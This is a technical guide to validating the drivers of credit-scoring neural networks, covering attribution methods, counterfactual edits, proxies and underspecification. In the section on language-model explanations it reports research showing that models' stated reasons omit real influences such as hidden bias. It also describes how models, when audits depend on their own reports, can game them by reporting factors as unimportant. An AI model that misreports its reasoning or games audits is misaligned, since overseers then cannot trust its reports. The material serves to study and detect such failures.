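Conditional sampling is the other main remedy. After setting one input, the validator draws the others from their distribution among similar borrowers, so the altered cases remain plausible. This requires a model of how the inputs vary together, which needs its own validation. It also means the test measures how well an input predicts the output, even if the network doesn't use that input. Suppose a network returns x₁ and ignores x₂, and the two inputs are standard normal variables with a correlation of 0.9. x₂ then predicts the output quite well, with a first-order index of 0.9² = 0.81, and a validator could easily mistake it for a strong driver. The total index of x₁ falls to 0.19, because x₁ can mostly be predicted from x₂. With independent sampling, the indices would correctly be 0 for x₂ and 1 for x₁.

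Changing inputs in groups is usually better for testing a claim about what the network itself uses. Conditional sampling is more useful for estimating how scores differ between realistic groups of borrowers. ALE curves keep cases plausible with little computation, but they cannot determine how to divide credit between duplicate columns because they still move one column at a time.

Checking afterwards whether altered cases are realistic is difficult. Blattner and colleagues changed ten inputs at once and then looked for real applicants who resembled the altered ones on those inputs, but the matches were too poor to use.

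### What attributions cannot reveal

At (2, 0) in the product example, both Shapley values are zero, just as they would be for a network that returned zero for everyone. From the attributions alone, nobody could tell whether raising x₂ matters. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, which the journal PNAS published in 2024, proved that this problem is general. Their theorem has four main premises:

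- The attribution method is complete, meaning that the attributions add up to the case's output minus the average output over a reference population.
- The method is linear. If the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, every input receives what its own function would receive alone.
- The reference population includes values outside the small range around the case that the user is asking about.
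- The possible models include functions that behave in any chosen way near the case and consist of straight pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

SHAP is complete and linear, and so is integrated gradients, which adds up derivatives along a path from a reference case. Suppose a user wants to know whether the output responds to an input near a given case, and relies only on the attribution. Let sensitivity be the probability of detecting a response that the rule guarantees for every responsive model, and specificity the guaranteed probability of clearing an unresponsive one. Then

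specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

If a rule is guaranteed to flag responsive models at least 90 percent of the time, the highest rate at which it can be guaranteed to clear unresponsive ones is 10 percent. Flagging models at random 90 percent of the time, without examining them, would do as well. The same limit applies to telling whether the output rises or falls.

The proof is simplest with one input, where completeness requires the attribution to equal the output at the case minus the average output. Two networks can have the same output at the case even if one rises nearby and the other falls. Changing each function far from the case can make their averages match without affecting this nearby behavior. The attributions are then identical, so no rule based on them can distinguish the networks.

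This worst-case result leaves open whether ordinary training produces networks for which attributions work better, as they do for linear models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets, one of which covered credit approval. They varied one input at a time around a case, by up to 10 percent of the input's range in either direction, and compared the network's outputs with what each attribution method implied. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Derivatives and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs around one case, did much better on some of the tabular datasets but failed on others.

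A validator who changes the input and runs the network again is not subject to the theorem, because the new output directly answers the question. The remaining problem is how many changes to try. For one input, Bilodeau and colleagues give a test that never flags an unresponsive model and detects a response of at least ε within a range δ with probability

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

where n is the number of runs and L is the steepest slope the network can have. If L is 1, ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.05, five runs give more than 90 percent. For ten inputs that may matter only in combination, the number rises to roughly 20,000, and it grows exponentially with the number of inputs. A validator also needs a reasonable limit on the slope. Even so, for a claim that names one driver and a size, the plain sensitivity test is both cheaper and more reliable than an attribution.

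### Explanation tools on credit models

The most detailed public comparison on lending data gives a more favourable picture of SHAP. Blattner and colleagues tested tools from seven companies and open-source versions. They used credit bureau records for just over 600,000 card applicants, split evenly between training and testing, with 652 inputs. They built two simple models, a logistic regression and a small neural network, on 44 of the inputs. Two complex models, a larger neural network and a set of boosted decision trees, used all 652.

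For 3,000 applicants whom a model would have rejected, most of the tools named four drivers of each rejection. The researchers then looked for other applicants with similar values on those four inputs. If the model would have accepted many of these neighbours, the named drivers did not account for the rejection. In another test, they moved the four inputs in a favourable direction and recorded the change in the predicted probability of default:

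| Source of the four drivers | Complex models: neighbours accepted | Complex models: change in default probability | Logistic regression: neighbours accepted | Logistic regression: change in default probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, largest positive values | 4% | −4 points | 9% | −7 points |
| LIME | 28% | +1 point | 18% | −12 points |
| Random inputs | 33% | 0 | 27% | +1 point |

On the complex models, LIME did little better than choosing inputs at random, and changing the drivers it named raised the predicted risk slightly. It did much better on the logistic regression, probably because that model is close to the linear approximation LIME makes. SHAP did worse on the complex models when tools ranked inputs by absolute value, which mixes inputs that raised the applicant's risk with those that lowered it.

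In a separate task, closer to a validator's work, each tool named the ten main drivers of a model's overall behaviour and the direction of each. In 14 of 16 SHAP-based answers across three models, the named inputs changed predictions more than either ten random inputs or the ten inputs most closely correlated with them. The effects on the neural network were small because its predictions depended on hundreds of columns. Overall directions were hard to give, and one company declined to give them. An input can raise risk for some applicants and lower it for others unless the developers constrain the network to be monotone.

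The tools often disagreed about the ten drivers. On the complex models, two answers shared about 2 of 10 inputs on average, and two SHAP-based answers shared 2.7. When the researchers grouped inputs by the type of credit information, agreement between SHAP-based answers rose to 8 of 10. Some increase would happen anyway, since a few broad categories are easier to agree on than 652 columns. But the increase is also consistent with tools dividing importance differently among correlated inputs.

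These results are compatible with the impossibility theorem. FinRegLab tested whether the inputs a tool named mattered more than other inputs, while Bilodeau's team studied how the output responds to a small change in one input for one case. SHAP can be good at picking out the inputs that matter more and still be poor at showing how the output responds to such a change. FinRegLab's comparison had no known right answer, as Blattner and colleagues acknowledge, so it could not establish that the tools had found the most important drivers. A validator can reasonably use SHAP to list possible undocumented drivers, and should then test each one directly.

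Newer comparisons of SHAP and LIME give mixed results. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) found SHAP generally more stable than LIME, but says no method is likely to be best for every dataset and model. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) found both unstable on a neural network. With census data, SHAP scored 13.5 for robustness and LIME 17.8, against 85.0 for DeepLIFT, a method that traces contributions back through the layers. Both also averaged below 50 on two lending and banking datasets. In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026), SHAP and LIME each failed a check of faithfulness to the model in 6 percent of cases on housing data, but SHAP failed in 26 percent and LIME in 20 percent on wine data. A good result on one dataset is therefore weak evidence for another, and developers can also build a model to appear free of problems under such tests.

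### Dependence on inputs and dependence on a concept

All these procedures measure how the output depends on the columns, even when the network recombines them. Sometimes the pattern suggests that the network has combined certain columns. In the small network, the derivatives with respect to utilisation and the debt ratio are equal for every borrower, so the output depends on them only through their sum. Such patterns are much harder to spot among hundreds of columns, unless the developers have made the network additive. If a network infers an applicant's age from other columns, as in the earlier example, the tests may show that each of those columns matters, but not that the network has combined them into an estimate of age.

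The product example also illustrates the earlier point that different mechanisms can produce the same outputs, because the product can be written in another way:

x₁·x₂ = [(x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)²] / 4

One network might have an internal feature for the product of two inputs, while another has features for their sum and difference. Both networks have the same outputs, derivatives, response curves, Sobol indices and Shapley values in every case. If the documented driver is the difference between the inputs, such as income minus spending, only the second network represents it, but no test in this section can distinguish the two networks.

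## Testing through edits to text, images and records

In the lending case, income stability has no column of its own, so the validator has to edit the transaction history to change it. The test compares the model's scores on two versions of the history that differ only in how stable the income is. Most of the work is making sure that nothing else has changed.

### Effects for one customer and for the portfolio

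The concept effect is an average over customers. The effect for one customer is the log-odds for that customer's history with a CV of 0.25 minus the log-odds for the same history with a CV of 0.05. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) define individual and average effects similarly for language models, and they edit both versions of each pair when they estimate the average. Validators should also edit both versions, because any traces of editing, such as rounded amounts, then appear in both and mostly cancel.

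Whoever designs the edit must also decide whether to update the concepts that the edited one normally influences. Toker and colleagues specify which concepts influence which, change one, recompute those that depend on it, and have a language model write the new text. In the lending case, this would mean adding the missed payments that uneven income tends to cause. Suppose uneven income adds 0.35 to the log-odds directly and causes half a missed payment on average, and each missed payment adds 0.4. Changing both would then add 0.55 on average. The documented range covers only the direct response, so it should be compared with 0.35.

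The same choice arises with images. *Leveraging Foundation Models for Causal Generative Modeling* (2026) describes a method that lists the concepts in a picture and changes one. The method then works out the consequences from a causal graph drawn up by another model and generates a new picture from the result. The graph becomes part of the test, so the validator has to check it too.

The procedure has five steps:

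1. List the concepts in the case, including any that the documentation omits but an edit might disturb. For a transaction history, these include average income, type of employer and payment dates.
2. Write or generate the pairs. A short program can rescale deposits, but free text needs a person or a language model to rewrite it.
3. Check the pairs against the list before looking at any scores.
4. Run the model on both versions, and repeat the runs if the same input can give different outputs.
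5. Average the differences and calculate an interval.

The first step can fail if two items on the list describe the same thing. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025), a study of whether language models' explanations match their behaviour, used GPT-4o to list the concepts in medical exam questions. For one patient, GPT-4o listed the reason for the visit and the symptoms as separate concepts. Both were the same chest pain, sweating and nausea, so neither could be changed without changing the other.

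Deleting a concept is riskier than replacing it. In one question, GPT-4o could delete the statement that a patient was anorexic, but a model could still infer the diagnosis because the text mentioned that she refused meals and called herself fat. Matton and colleagues expect fewer problems with replacement, because the edited text gives the model a new value to use.

### An edit that changes two concepts

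Suppose a customer's monthly deposits alternate between 2,850 and 3,150, which gives a CV of 0.05, and debt payments come to 9,000 a year. The validator needs a version with a CV of 0.25. A careless editor might lower the smaller deposits until the CV is right, which happens at 1,890. But this also cuts annual income from 36,000 to 30,240, so debt burden rises from 25 to 30 percent. A careful editor would alternate between 2,250 and 3,750, which leaves annual income unchanged. With invented scores, the versions might compare like this:

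| Version | Monthly deposits | CV | Debt burden | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting version | 2,850 and 3,150 | 0.05 | 25% | 0 |
| Careful edit | 2,250 and 3,750 | 0.25 | 25% | +0.30 |
| Careless edit | 1,890 and 3,150 | 0.25 | 30% | +0.50 |
| Placebo edit | 2,394 and 2,646 | 0.05 | 30% | +0.20 |

The result of the careless edit falls within the documented range of 0.2 to 0.6, so the score alone does not reveal the mistake. A reviewer who did not make the edit can catch it by recalculating every listed concept for both versions and seeing that debt burden has changed.

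A placebo edit is a matched control that leaves the tested concept unchanged. Here it removes the same 5,760 from the year's income, spread evenly across the deposits. If the careless edit had changed only stability, the placebo should have no effect, but it adds 0.20.

In a back-edit, a second person who has not seen the original makes the income in the edited version stable again. If given the careless version, this person would even out the deposits around their new average, to 2,394 and 2,646, which leaves the score 0.20 too high. Following the same instruction with the careful version restores the original deposits and score.

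Language models that write edits make similar mistakes. When Matton and colleagues asked GPT-4o to swap the races of a Black man and a White woman in a story, it also swapped their genders. In another case it deleted the word "man" but left "he" and "his". They checked 50 edits from each of two datasets and found errors in 6 percent of one sample and 10 percent of the other. With only 50 edits in a sample, an observed rate of 10 percent is compatible with a true rate from about 4 to 21 percent. If a tenth of the edits fail to change the concept at all, the estimated effect will be about a tenth too small.

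Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, found that their editing model often confused the two people in a question, so they renamed the people Person 1 and Person 2. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) compares edits that damage a paper's argument with neutral edits, which serve as placebos. Human annotators check that each damaging edit affects the argument, is plausible and changes no more than necessary.

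Discarding bad edits can itself introduce bias. *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) reports both the share of generated edits that pass its checks and the quality of those that pass. A validator should report both too, and check which customers' edits were discarded. If most of the discarded edits belong to self-employed customers, the estimate is weak evidence about that group.

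### Estimating the effects in the lending case

Suppose the validator edits the histories of 400 customers, and the individual effects of a standard fall in stability average 0.35 with a standard deviation of 0.3. The 95 percent interval for the average is about 0.32 to 0.38, entirely within the documented range, so the size claim passes.

The interval is narrow because each customer is compared with themselves. If log-odds vary between customers with a standard deviation of 1, comparing 400 customers with stable incomes to 400 without would give a margin of about 0.14 instead of 0.03.

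To test for the effect of region, the validator replaces the names of shops and branches with the names of similar ones in another region, keeping every amount and date. The log-odds of default rise by 0.15 on average, with an interval of 0.13 to 0.17, which would raise a 5 percent probability of default to about 5.8 percent. The effect exceeds the tolerance of 0.05, so the exclusion claim fails. As a placebo, the validator swaps shop names for others from the same region, which moves the log-odds by only 0.01. The network is therefore probably not just reacting to unfamiliar names.

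An average effect near zero would not have shown that region had no effect on the network's output, because increases for some customers could cancel decreases for others. The validator should therefore also look at the largest individual effects. The result for stability does not show whether the network follows stability itself or something else the edit changed. Finding out requires cases built to separate the two.

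If a language model gives answers instead of scores, testers need to run it repeatedly to measure how often it chooses each answer. Matton and colleagues collected 50 responses to each version of a question. Even with 50 responses, if the model chooses an answer about half the time, the measured share for that answer has a margin of error of roughly 14 percentage points. Matton and colleagues reduced this noise with a statistical model that pools information across similar concepts and questions.

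### Stated reasons and measured effects

Language models can explain their answers in words, and reading an explanation is much cheaper than editing hundreds of cases. To find out how far such explanations can be trusted, Matton and colleagues calculated two numbers for each concept in a question. The first is its effect on the model's answers. If P(y) is the share of responses that give answer y to the original question and P′(y) the share after the edit, the effect is

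Σ P′(y) · ln[P′(y) / P(y)]

summed over the answers and averaged over the edits. It is zero if the shares stay the same and has no upper limit. The second number is the effect that the explanations imply, which is the share of them that present the concept as an influence on the answer. Faithfulness is the correlation between the two numbers across the concepts in a question, so it runs from −1 to 1.

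This measure of effect has no direction. A validator who is testing a documented direction should keep the signed difference in log-odds.

The study used 30 questions designed to elicit social bias and 30 medical exam questions. The three models are now old, but the results are a useful baseline:

| Model | Faithfulness on bias questions (90% interval) | Faithfulness on medical questions (90% interval) |
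|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The intervals overlap too much to rank the models, but the individual questions are more informative. In one, a rich man and a low-income man help at a bake sale, and the model must say which of them is incompetent. All three models nearly always answered that this was undetermined, and the two GPT models explained that the situation was ambiguous. But when an edit removed any mention of the men's wealth, both GPT models often chose the man who had asked for help. That mention had apparently triggered a safety measure that the explanations left out.

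When the edit swapped the men's wealth instead, GPT-3.5 became more than twice as likely to choose the man asking for help, who was now the rich one. Its explanations never gave wealth as a reason, so they also hid a social bias.

On the medical questions, the explanations omitted clinical evidence that affected the answers. In a question about a young woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice, her mental status on arrival had the largest effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, at 0.32, but none of its explanations cited it. All of them cited her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07.

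Newer models' explanations still leave out influences on their answers. Luo and colleagues applied a simplified version of the measure to open models from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families and found correlations of 0.62 to 0.78 on bias questions. On factual questions where a planted hint had changed the model's answer, the correlations were only 0.27 and 0.34. When they removed from each question everything the explanation had not credited and asked again, the correlations on the hint questions rose to 0.87 and 0.92. The gains on the bias questions were smaller, and the intervals overlapped. This method changes the answer to fit the explanation, so a validator who used it would be testing a different system from the model alone.

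### Cited factors and reasons for rejection

Pawar and colleagues, who work at the bank BNY, asked language models to choose a financial adviser for each of 100 synthetic clients and to rate the risk of 100 synthetic prompts. The models also had to name the three factors that had influenced them most, in order. The researchers then measured how necessary and how sufficient each factor was. Averaged over eight model configurations, four of which were GPT-5.4 with different amounts of reasoning, the results were:

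| Measure | Choosing an adviser | Rating prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of stated order with necessity | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Correlation of stated order with sufficiency | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| An uncited factor was more necessary than the weakest cited one | 58% | 26% |
| An uncited factor was more sufficient than the weakest cited one | 58% | 9% |

The stated order is therefore somewhat informative, but the three cited factors are often not the three strongest. The 58 percent figures probably exaggerate the problem. Each score rests on only three runs, and the comparison is between the strongest of about 15 uncited client factors and the weakest of the three cited ones, so chance alone would produce some reversals. The prompts contained at most four risk factors, so there were far fewer opportunities for chance reversals.

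More reasoning helped GPT-5.4 choose which factors to cite. With no reasoning, 76 percent of its adviser explanations left out a factor that was more sufficient than the weakest one cited. At the highest reasoning setting, 40 percent did. The order of the cited factors did not improve as steadily.

The type of edit also affects the scores. In a comparison on two Claude models, replacing the first-cited client factor with a very different value changed the recommendation about 62 percent of the time, compared with about 53 percent for blanking it out. A necessity score therefore needs a description of the edit used.

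A reason for rejecting an option can be easier to test, because the reason is often missing information, which the tester can supply. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, gave small open models quiz questions about films and people, with a short profile of each candidate answer. If a model said it had rejected a film because the profile did not give the director's date of death, Rastogi added a sentence with a date and asked again. As a placebo, Rastogi instead added an irrelevant sentence of similar length. Rastogi also made the same two additions to the profile of an option that the model had not mentioned.

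In the main test, which covered three models and about 380 questions, only the missing fact moved the choice to the rejected option in 25 cases, and only the placebo did in 7. The stated reason therefore seemed to matter in some cases, but the difference was not significant on three other models. The difference also weakened when Rastogi compared only sentences that fitted the text about equally well.

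The strongest result came from an irrelevant sentence, not from the missing fact. With six options, the sentence changed the choice more often when it was in the rejected option's profile than when it was in the unmentioned option's, by 36 cases to 9. Without a placebo in the same place, a tester could easily have attributed such changes to the stated reason. The program that read the answers also needed checking, because it at first mistook the rejected option for the chosen one in 17 percent of the responses that could be checked. This error would have produced six significant results instead of four.

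Asking a model for a reason can affect its answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that current tests do not suit models' explanations of themselves, partly because small changes in a prompt, including a request for an explanation, can change how well a model performs. The request should at least be worded the same way in both versions of a pair.

The model being tested can also write the edit. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asks models for the smallest change that would reverse their answer. It then checks whether the answer reverses, how much of the text changed, and whether the change affected words that people had marked as evidence. The last check measures agreement with people's reasoning, not whether the explanation is true of the model.

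### Why explanations can still help predict behaviour

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reach a more favourable result by asking a different question: does an explanation help someone predict what the model will do in a similar case? They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases, most of them real records on subjects such as heart disease and income, that differed in up to two features. Five other models predicted the answer to the second case, once with the explanation of the first and once without. If A is the accuracy of the predictions, the score is

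(A with explanation − A without) / (1 − A without)

which is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered. It ranged from 11 to 37 percent across the models. Explanations from the model itself also did better, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, than those from other models that had given the same answer. This suggests that they contain some information that an outsider could not work out from the answer alone.

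These findings are compatible with the earlier ones, mainly because an explanation can be useful on average and still omit a factor. If explanations raise the accuracy of predictions from 70 to 80 percent, they deliver a third of the possible improvement, but a fifth of the predictions are still wrong. Or suppose a language model assesses loans, and its explanations correctly cite missed payments and debt burden but never region. Anyone who reads them will predict most decisions better, even if region adds 0.15 to the log-odds in every decision. Editing the region would reveal the omission, which might not show up in an average over ordinary cases.

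Mayne and colleagues found that 5 to 15 percent of explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let four men die rather than swerve into four women, and gave a principle of not taking active measures as its reason. When the genders were swapped, it swerved into the men.

The score also depends on which cases are tested. The average improvement in predictions ranged from 6 percent on moral dilemmas to 43 percent on diabetes records. Luo and colleagues used the same score on their hint questions, which they had selected because the hint changed the answer. The score was negative for both models, meaning that the explanations made the predictions worse.

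Mayne and colleagues object that editing one concept at a time misses interactions and can create unrealistic cases, such as cancer patients with medically inconsistent records. This is a fair reason to check edits and to change some concepts together. But comparing pairs of real records that differ in two features cannot show how much each feature contributed, which we must know to support a claim about one documented driver.

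### Choosing which factors to check

Editing only the factors listed as important in a model's explanations would never reveal an influence that the explanations omit. A validator with a limited budget might still take this approach, since explanations carry some information. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* that it can also encourage omissions.

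In one setup, a model reports an importance p between 0 and 1 for each factor. The factor's true importance Δ is the share of edits to it that change the answer. An auditor estimates Δ from n edits, and the model's penalty is the squared difference between p and the estimate. Because the estimate is noisy, even a truthful report (p = Δ) has an average penalty of Δ(1 − Δ)/n. With Δ at 0.5 and three edits, the average penalty is about 0.08 for a truthful report and about 0.33 for a report of zero.

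A truthful report is better if the auditor checks the factor. But if the chance of a check is proportional to the reported importance, a factor reported as zero is never checked, so reporting zero carries no penalty. Rewarding the model for each reported factor creates the opposite problem, because exaggerating factors that have no influence then increases the reward.

The remedy is to choose some checks independently of the report. In simulations with an agent that maximised its score, 63 percent of reports were truthful when all checks depended on the report. When the auditor kept the same total number of checks but set aside 10 percent of the budget to spread evenly over all factors, about 98 percent were truthful.

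Commercial language models usually chose the report that had the highest payoff when Zhang and colleagues showed them the payoffs, but adapted much less when given only the audit rule. The incentive to choose reports by payoff is therefore a greater concern if developers use audit results to train or select models. Even without that incentive, a validator needs some checks that do not depend on the report, because only those can find factors the report omits.

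Developers can also train models to disclose what influences them. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) inserted words into questions and rewarded two models for mentioning the insertion only when it had changed their answer. The correlation between an insertion's influence on the answer and the model's mention of it rose from near zero to as much as 0.66. Another training method taught the models to predict which insertions would change their answers, but the models still did not mention those insertions in their explanations.

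The improvement carried over to new datasets, but weakly or not at all to another kind of insertion, such as a phrase stating the user's opinion. A good disclosure score on one kind of edit is therefore weak evidence that a model would disclose the influence of region in a loan application.

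## Stress tests that separate a driver from its proxies

The edit that makes a customer's income less stable also lowers their income in the leanest month, from 2,850 to 2,250 in the earlier example. A network that used only the leanest month's income would therefore respond to the edit too. That income would then be a proxy, a factor correlated with the documented driver that the network uses in its place. To find out which one the network uses, the validator needs cases where income stability and the leanest month's income would lead to different outputs.

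### Why held-out data cannot separate them

Developers usually test a network on held-out data, which they set aside before training. Liang (2025) explains in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* that the error on this data estimates performance on new data from the same distribution. Testing on held-out data can therefore miss the same problems as the back-test described earlier.

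Suppose half of a bank's customers have stable incomes, and 3 percent of them default, compared with 9 percent of the others. A payroll label appears on the deposits of 95 percent of the stable customers and 5 percent of the unstable ones, but it doesn't help predict default once stability is known. Network A uses stability, and network B uses the label. The AUC, a common measure of how well a network ranks customers, is the probability that a randomly chosen defaulter gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen non-defaulter, with ties counting half. On held-out data, A has an AUC of 0.63 and B has 0.62. Few banks would reject a network over that difference. But B gives a customer with a payroll label and an unstable income a 3.3 percent chance of default, when the true chance is 9 percent.

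An easy check is to train a simple model on the suspected proxy alone. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) trains models only on the metadata of a fake news collection and treats their success as a reason to distrust the benchmark. Language researchers have used the same check on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) recounts that models given only the second sentence scored well above chance, partly because negation was a strong clue to contradiction. If a proxy-only model does nearly as well as the network, the network's accuracy is weak evidence that it uses the documented driver.

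### The pneumonia model that treated asthma as protective

In the mid-1990s, researchers tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk ones at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. Caruana, Lou and colleagues recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that the researchers still decided not to use the networks on patients, because a simpler model had learned from the same data that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

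The pattern was real. Doctors regarded asthma as a serious risk, so hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment brought their death rate below that of other patients. Patients with asthma also tended to seek care sooner, according to lecture slides by Caruana (2017). The model's 46 inputs covered medical history, examinations, laboratory tests and chest X-rays, but not the treatment that followed, so asthma could act as a proxy for intensive care. Held-out patients had received the same care, so a model that treated asthma as protective would score better on them. Using that model to decide admissions could have denied patients with asthma the care that made its predictions accurate.

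High accuracy on the test set did not reveal the asthma problem. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a talk summary for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, Caruana describes how the rule appeared in the output of a less accurate model built from readable rules. The researchers took it to the project's doctors. Nobody had found the pattern in the neural network itself, but the team inferred that the network must have learned it too. They knew how to fix this problem but decided against using the network because it might contain similar patterns that they could not see. When Caruana and colleagues later fitted a readable model to records of 14,199 patients, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, and they suspected the same cause.

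The simplest test that could have exposed the problem was to change asthma from "no" to "yes" in a patient's record and run the network again. If the network had learned the pattern, the predicted risk would have fallen where doctors expected it to rise.

To show that asthma stood in for treatment, researchers need a different test group, asthmatic patients who did not receive intensive care. Suppose, using invented rates, that 6 percent of asthmatic patients die with intensive care and 25 percent die without it. If 95 percent receive it, about 7 percent die overall, which is below the 10.9 percent death rate in the actual dataset. A prediction of 7 percent matches the average for asthmatic patients, but testing the 5 percent without intensive care separately would show that it is far too low for them. In practice, there may be very few such patients, and doctors may have kept them out of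 intensive care because their illness was mild. Researchers cannot ethically create more cases by withholding treatment.

Whether the pattern is a fault depends on the model's purpose. In the slides for *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022), the original model is correct for actuarial use but needs repair before anyone uses it for treatment decisions. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die under the usual care, while a doctor needs to know what would happen without that care.

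### Building cases in which the two disagree

A validator can find such cases in existing data or construct them:

| Type of case | Lending example | What it tests | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural exceptions | Sales staff with a payroll label and uneven commission | Whether real scores follow stability or the label | Exceptions may also differ in other ways |
| Reweighted sample | The same exceptions, counted more heavily | Whether the network still ranks customers well when the label is no help | A few customers can dominate the result |
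| Synthetic combinations | Edited accounts with equal stability but different leanest months | Which of the two moves the score | Some combinations could not occur |
| Other periods or regions | Accounts from a region where employers do not use the label | Whether performance survives a changed correlation | Many other things change too |
| Extreme values | Income that arrives in a single month | Where the documented response breaks down | The case may lie outside the model's intended use |

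Natural exceptions have the advantage that the bank knows what happened to them. In a sample of 10,000 customers with the proportions above, 250 have unstable incomes and a payroll label, and 250 have stable incomes and no label. If the validator counts each of these 500 customers 19 times, the label and stability are no longer correlated. Network A's AUC stays at 0.63, but network B's falls from 0.62 to 0.50, no better than chance. This reweighting makes the estimates less precise, because the effective sample size (the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights) drops from 10,000 to 1,900. Reweighting is impossible if the sample contains no exceptions.

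Synthetic combinations can fill that gap. The editing methods are the same as before, but the validator now chooses versions that set the driver against a particular proxy. These three accounts all have an annual income of about 36,000 and a CV of 0.25:

| Monthly income | Leanest month |
|---|---|
| Eleven months of 2,774 and one of 5,488 | 2,774 |
| Six months of 2,250 and six of 3,750 | 2,250 |
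| Eleven months of 3,226 and one of 512 | 512 |

A network that uses stability as the developers define it should give all three nearly the same score. If the score worsens sharply down the table, the network is responding to low-income months. A lender might prefer that, since a bonus is not a warning sign, but the documented driver would still be wrong. The validator should also vary the order of the months, in case the network is reacting to when the unusual month occurs.

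People can also write new cases specifically to defeat a shortcut. For the language test ANLI, annotators wrote sentences that fooled strong models, which made clues such as negation less useful. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* instead uses newly written items to help separate reliance on shortcuts from memory of the test, since none of the models can have seen them in training.

Testing on data from other periods or regions is realistic, but a poor result is harder to interpret. If the network does worse in a new region, it may have relied on a misleading payroll label, or local employer closures may have changed the relationship between income and default. Comparing naturally occurring cases within the region where the label and stability don't match helps distinguish these explanations. A good result is also limited evidence if the label and stability are as closely correlated in the new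 region.

Extreme values need the most care, because a network's output far from its training data may reflect little that it learned. In the pneumonia data, few patients were older than 95, and the readable model's risk estimate fell above age 100, a drop that Caruana and colleagues thought was probably not real. Data can also have gaps between its minimum and maximum. The recorded heart rates ranged from very low to very high, but none were between 40 and 120, apparently because staff had entered normal rates as zero. A test at 80 beats per minute would therefore have used a healthy value that was absent from the training data.

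Before running a stress test, the validator should check whether the case could occur, whether the data contains similar cases, and whether the case falls within the model's documented use. A strange score for an impossible account is little evidence about the driver. If the case is possible but outside the documented use, the validator should record the result as a limit on the model. A failure within the documented use counts against the claim that the model follows the driver, even if the case is rare.

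### Identical training, different behaviour

Proxies also create a problem when a bank retrains the same network. If the driver and the proxy fit the data about equally well, which one the network uses may depend on chance. To study this problem, a team led by Google researchers trained models repeatedly, changing only small details such as the random seed, which determines random choices in training, including the network's starting weights (D'Amour and colleagues, *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, 2020). The models performed equally well on held-out data but differently in stress tests. The team found this in image, language and medical prediction models, and called a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models with equally strong held-out performance. Google Research's summary for general readers, *How Underspecification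 Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, adds that behaviour can vary between training runs even after developers have dealt with known problems such as poorly chosen data.

The team used three kinds of stress test. The first compares performance across subgroups, the second uses data from a different distribution, and the third changes particular inputs and checks whether the output responds consistently. In the lending case, these could be tests on self-employed customers, accounts from a new region, and the three edited accounts above.

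Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in a direct test of drivers. In *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, they predicted ten-year survival after treatment for prostate cancer. They used a survey of five clinicians to help identify nine inputs, including tumour stage, that should only lower predicted survival as they rise. A set of boosted decision trees trained on 68,345 patients had an AUC of 0.77, but its average prediction sometimes rose as tumour stage or either of two other inputs increased. A second model, which the researchers forced to respect the clinicians' directions, also had an AUC of 0.77, so held-out performance gave no reason to prefer either. The two kinds of model became more alike as the training sample grew to 8,000 patients, but then the difference levelled off, so more data of the same kind may not solve the problem.

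In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained 100 networks in each of many settings, separately varying the starting weights, the order of the training data and dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. Networks with similar accuracy still disagreed on individual cases. Different starting weights often caused the most disagreement, and on tabular data they generally led to the least overlap in the inputs that attribution methods ranked highest. As Apicella and colleagues acknowledge, attributions are only indirect evidence of what a network uses. Still, a validator who wants to know how far retraining can change a network should vary the starting weights, because reshuffling the data alone may make the network look more stable than it is.

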